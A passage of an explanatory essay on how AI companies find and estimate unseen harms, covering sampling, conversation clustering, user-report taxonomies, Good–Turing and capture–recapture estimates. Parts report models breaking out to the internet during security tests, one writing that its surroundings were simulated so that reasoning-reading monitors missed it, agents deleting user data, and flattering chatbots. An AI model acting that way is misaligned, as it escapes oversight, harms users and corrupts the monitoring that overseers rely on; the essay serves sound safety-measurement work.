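A company that reviews only the messages its detector flags learns how many of the flags are wrong, but nothing about the messages that passed. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, reviewers would read the 65 flagged ones and find 16 harmful. The four leaks of personal data would be among the 935 messages that nobody read. If the company retrained the detector on the reviewed messages, the new training data would contain no leaks either, and the gap would remain after every update. To find an unseen risk, people have to review messages selected for some reason other than a flag.

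### Random review of unflagged cases

A reviewer who reads a random sample of unflagged messages can find any harm they recognise, even if it isn't in the detector's taxonomy. But serious harms are rare, so the sample must be large. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, a reviewer has to read about 3/p messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs at rate p.

| Rate of the unseen harm | Cases to read | Hours at one minute per case |
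|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

Random review therefore works for fairly common harms, such as the possible signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI estimated were present in 0.07% of weekly users. If a team had read one week of conversations from about 4,300 randomly chosen users, there would have been a 95% chance that the sample included at least one such user. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, people cannot read enough conversations, and a single case might look like an oddity.

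A language model can do most of the reading. Suppose it screens a million randomly chosen conversations, ten of which are harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A person would then have nine harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones to read, which could be done in 17 hours. As with Anthropic's self-assessment, the model can flag only the harms it recognises.

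Pinterest has sampled its traffic in this way every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) explains how the company estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy. The system draws a sample from everything users saw that day, and a language model labels each item according to the written policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score from Pinterest's existing detectors, but is never zero. To calculate prevalence, the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't depend on the detectors' thresholds.

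Favoring high scores is a drawback when looking for an unseen risk. If two items have the same number of views and scores of 0.50 and 0.01, the sample is about 50 times as likely to include the first. A harm that the detectors score low will seldom be sampled, and when it is, it is weighted so heavily that the day's estimate jumps. A team looking for unseen risks would do better to draw part of its sample without regard to the scores, which Pinterest's formula also allows.

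Labelling errors matter more as harms get rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. If the labeller's error rates are known, a standard correction removes the excess:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a measured prevalence of 0.19% corrects to 0.1%. But for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 views, the same labeller would measure 0.101%, nearly all of it error, and a slight mistake about the false-positive rate would make the corrected figure badly wrong. For harms this rare, the labels are useful only as leads for a person to check. Pinterest's labeller also applies existing policies, so it can show how much of a known harm the detectors miss, but it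 would have to be given a more open question to find a harm that no policy covers.

### Grouping conversations without preset categories

Analysts can also sort traffic into groups of similar conversations and look for groups that seem wrong. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system of this kind at Anthropic. It works in five steps:

1. A language model notes several attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. The system counts simpler ones, such as the number of turns, directly.
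2. Another model turns the description of the task into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters of near neighbours.
3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, in a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones.
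5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the clusters by, for example, the share of conversations that a safety classifier flagged.

Nobody gives Clio a list of harms at any step. It put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

By grouping similar conversations, Clio found many accounts that had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that judged each one correctly would have passed them all. The size of the cluster led staff to investigate the accounts, and they found a coordinated operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections, because it could not predict what people would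 try. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to both harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed and harmless ones that they had flagged.

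The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, so these percentages don't measure recall. False alarms were concentrated in job applications, probably because CVs are full of personal information, and in programming questions involving security. The classifiers also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

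These misses were new forms of harms that Anthropic's policy already covered. The team compared the classifiers with Claude's concern scores, which it treated as the truth, so a harm that neither recognised would have looked like agreement. If the harm was common enough to form a cluster, an analyst might still notice it from the cluster's title. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for rare but serious cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

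OpenAI has tried a search that starts from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. The models then judged whether the chatbot had done anything to cause the change, without a list of faults to look for, and grouped the results. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. In one case, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro by writing one that deleted whole rows of data. The problem was not obvious until the user ran the macro and complained.

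This method can also miss harms, because some of them please the user. The chatbots in the delusion logs were often warm and flattering, and a fraudster who gets a good scam letter has no reason to be upset. OpenAI's search did find a user asking for help with messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. It found this user only because the messages themselves sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

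### Reports from outside the company

People harmed by AI often describe the harm in public before any company has a category for it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, collected 5.7 million posts made on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI and summarised them. It then extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", merged duplicates in batches until about 43,000 remained, and organised the 20,000 most common into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

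The researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. Their taxonomy fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It also contained harms that the expert list lacked:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay
- products that use people's data for training without proper consent
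- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI tools too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

About 8,500 posts concerned this last kind of grief. Their number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Rowe and colleagues note that the effect appeared in their data within days. No filter that scans messages for dangerous content would have detected this harm, because it came from the company's decision to withdraw a product.

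Even this open-ended study began by filtering for posts about AI harms. Two researchers tested the filter by checking 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The published precision of 70% and recall of 97% imply that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected posts were relevant. But that recall applies to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. The full collection had about nine rejected posts for every accepted one, though the team dropped some only because they were short. If one in 50 of the rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was nearer 80%. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true number missed could be several times higher or close to zero.

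The taxonomy also leaves out topics that few people mention. Some posts were about weapons development and the concentration of power, but too few to form their own subcategories. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. Most importantly, people can report a harm only if they notice it and connect it with AI. A person who still believes a chatbot's flattery won't complain about it, and neither will someone whose agent leaked a file without a trace. Complaints made directly to a company have similar gaps. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, and noted that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

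### Searching again once a risk is known

After someone has found a new kind of incident, a company can search its records for more like it. This is much easier than looking for a risk no one has named, but Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how such a search can still go wrong.

Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate, staff came across a set from tests with internet access that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

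In the wider search that followed, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those. If a model had reached an outside system without leaving such signs in the transcript, Claude's review could not have found it.

This search found all four known incidents again, but that is weak evidence that it misses few others. A search that misses half of all incidents would still catch four independent ones about 6% of the time, and these four were not independent, because the same partner built all the tests they came from. Checking a random sample of the rejected transcripts would help, but it could still leave many incidents undetected. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the 3/n bound would give a 95% upper limit of 0.1% of the rejected transcripts, or about 472,000.

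Network logs can help find some risks that a model's own text doesn't reveal, because they record which outside systems a machine contacted. In its July account, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### Estimating the chance of a new type

After these searches, a company will still want to know how many risks it has missed. Biologists had the same problem with animal species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used the number of rarely caught species to learn about those nobody had caught. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted later treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary, and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in them.

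The simplest tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort n cases into types, and let f₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. Then:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ f₁/n

Suppose a safety team has confirmed 2,000 harmful cases, and 30 types of harm occur only once among them. The chance that the next harmful case will be of a new type is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

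This works because any of the 2,000 cases could have arrived last, and the last case would have been new only if no other case shared its type. That is true of 30 of the 2,000 cases, or 1.5%. The estimate does not give the number of unseen types, because the 1.5% could consist of a few dozen uncommon types or thousands of very rare ones.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples, with an error bound that depends only on the number of cases, not the number of types. In small samples, the estimate can vary widely. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three answers occur once, so the estimate is 3/15 = 0.20, close to the true value of 0.21. With four such answers it would have been 0.27, and with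 two it would have been 0.13.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to software. They ask how likely a user is to meet a defect that testers did not find, and show that f₁/n is on average at least as large as the true probability. In other words, it errs on the side of caution. Their simulation had 20 equally common defects:

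| Reports | Average estimate | Average true probability | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the estimate f₁/n was too low in nearly half of the samples. A developer with only one sample therefore cannot treat it as a safe upper limit, and would need to add a margin for sampling error.

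The bound also needs a record of every time a user met a defect. Public bug lists usually have one entry per defect, however many people ran into it, and a safety team that merges duplicate incident reports creates the same problem. Every type then occurs once, so the formula gives an unseen share of 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also cite a proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share without assumptions about how common the rare types are. This is compatible with the accuracy theorem because the theorem limits absolute error, while the proof concerns relative error. If the true share is 0.01%, an estimate of 0.1% is off by only 0.09 percentage points but is ten times the true value.

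### Blind-spot mass

A detector may need several training examples of a harm before it recognises it. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore measure the share of future cases that belong to types with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ = 1, this share is the probability that a new case belongs to a type with no examples in the data, which the Good–Turing formula estimates.

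The measure splits a detector's recall into two parts. Suppose 30% of harmful messages belong to types with fewer than five training examples, and the detector catches 40% of these and 90% of the rest. Its overall recall is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90% = 75%. Collecting more examples of the common types could raise this to 82% at most.

Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for τ = 5 in two unrelated datasets: movements recorded by wearable sensors, and 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as a sign that thin coverage is a general problem in machine learning. But the figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the cases. In another set of sensor data, the researchers first used 14 activities as the types, then split these into 78 types by sensor tilt and movement intensity. Blind-spot mass rose although the data had not changed. With only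 275 hospital admissions and a detailed list of diagnoses, few codes could have reached five cases.

The calculation also took each type's share from the sample itself, so types that never occurred got a share of zero. The 95% therefore means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times in the sample, and it does not include diagnoses missing from the data.

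A safety team faces the same choice. If it counts all fraud as one type, it will have few singletons and a low estimate. If it separates fake invoices from romance scams and forged export papers, the estimate will rise. A useful division groups risks that the detector can generalise across and separates those it cannot. Tests on held-out categories can help to establish which are which.

### Estimating what two detectors both miss

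Good–Turing deals with new types. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases remain undiscovered. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and software engineers have used it with independent inspectors looking for faults in the same program.

Suppose one detector finds 200 harmful cases and another finds 150, with 100 in common. The first detector caught 100 of the second one's 150 cases, or two-thirds. If it also catches two-thirds of all harmful cases, its 200 finds imply a total of 300:

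estimated total = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different cases, so about 50 remain that both missed.

The method assumes that a case one detector misses is no harder than average for the other. Two guard models that share a base model, or draw training data from the same public collections, will probably break this assumption. Suppose there are another 700 harmful cases of a kind neither taxonomy includes. The counts are still 200, 150 and 100, and the estimate is still 50 missed cases, but the true number is 750.

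Detectors designed differently can still share a blind spot if they rely on the same evidence. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious of the four break-ins. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Another monitor that relied on the same text could make the same mistake. The two would then overlap heavily in what they caught, which would wrongly suggest that few risks remained.

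Comparing channels that fail for different reasons, such as a detector and a network log, helps find unseen risks. Having people review a random sample is better still, because chance alone decides which cases it contains. If reviewers find 20 harmful cases in the sample and the detector had flagged 12 of them, its recall is about 60%, whatever risk categories it uses. However, reviewers may also fail to recognise a harm.

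### Harms that the estimates leave out

All these estimates depend on what someone has recorded. If a detector flagged the 2,000 cases in the Good–Turing example, the 1.5% is the chance that the next case it flags will be of a new type. A harm it never flags adds nothing to f₁, however common that harm is.

Sometimes even the flags are lost. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, and that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no flags from those chats reached reviewers between May 2025 and April 2026. An estimate of missed cases based on the flag records for those months would have left out this traffic. Anthropic could check the chats later only because the raw transcripts still existed.

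The formulas also assume that future cases will come from the same mix as past ones. A team could not have predicted the wave of grief in August 2025 from a sample of June complaints, because OpenAI had not yet replaced the model. Rowe and colleagues saw a similar change in early 2026, when reports of runaway agents and related security problems rose steeply after companies released agents that could act on users' computers. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. After a release like this, a team has to start a new sample, and its first estimates will rest on few cases.

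Finally, the estimates count every case equally, however much damage it does. Suppose unseen types make up 1.5% of harmful cases and each case does one unit of damage. They then add an average of 0.015 units per harmful case. Now add a type that occurs once in ten million harmful cases and does a million units of damage. It raises the chance that a harmful case is of an unseen type by only 0.00001 percentage points, but it adds 0.1 units of expected damage per harmful case, more than six times as much as all the other unseen types combined. A sample of 2,000 harmful cases has a 0.02% chance of containing it.

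Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies each type's share by a weight for its severity. In their example from the sensor data, a fall gets a weight of 1 and walking gets 0.2. This helps a team decide which thinly covered types need more data first, but someone has to assign the weights, and no one can weight a type that no one has thought of.
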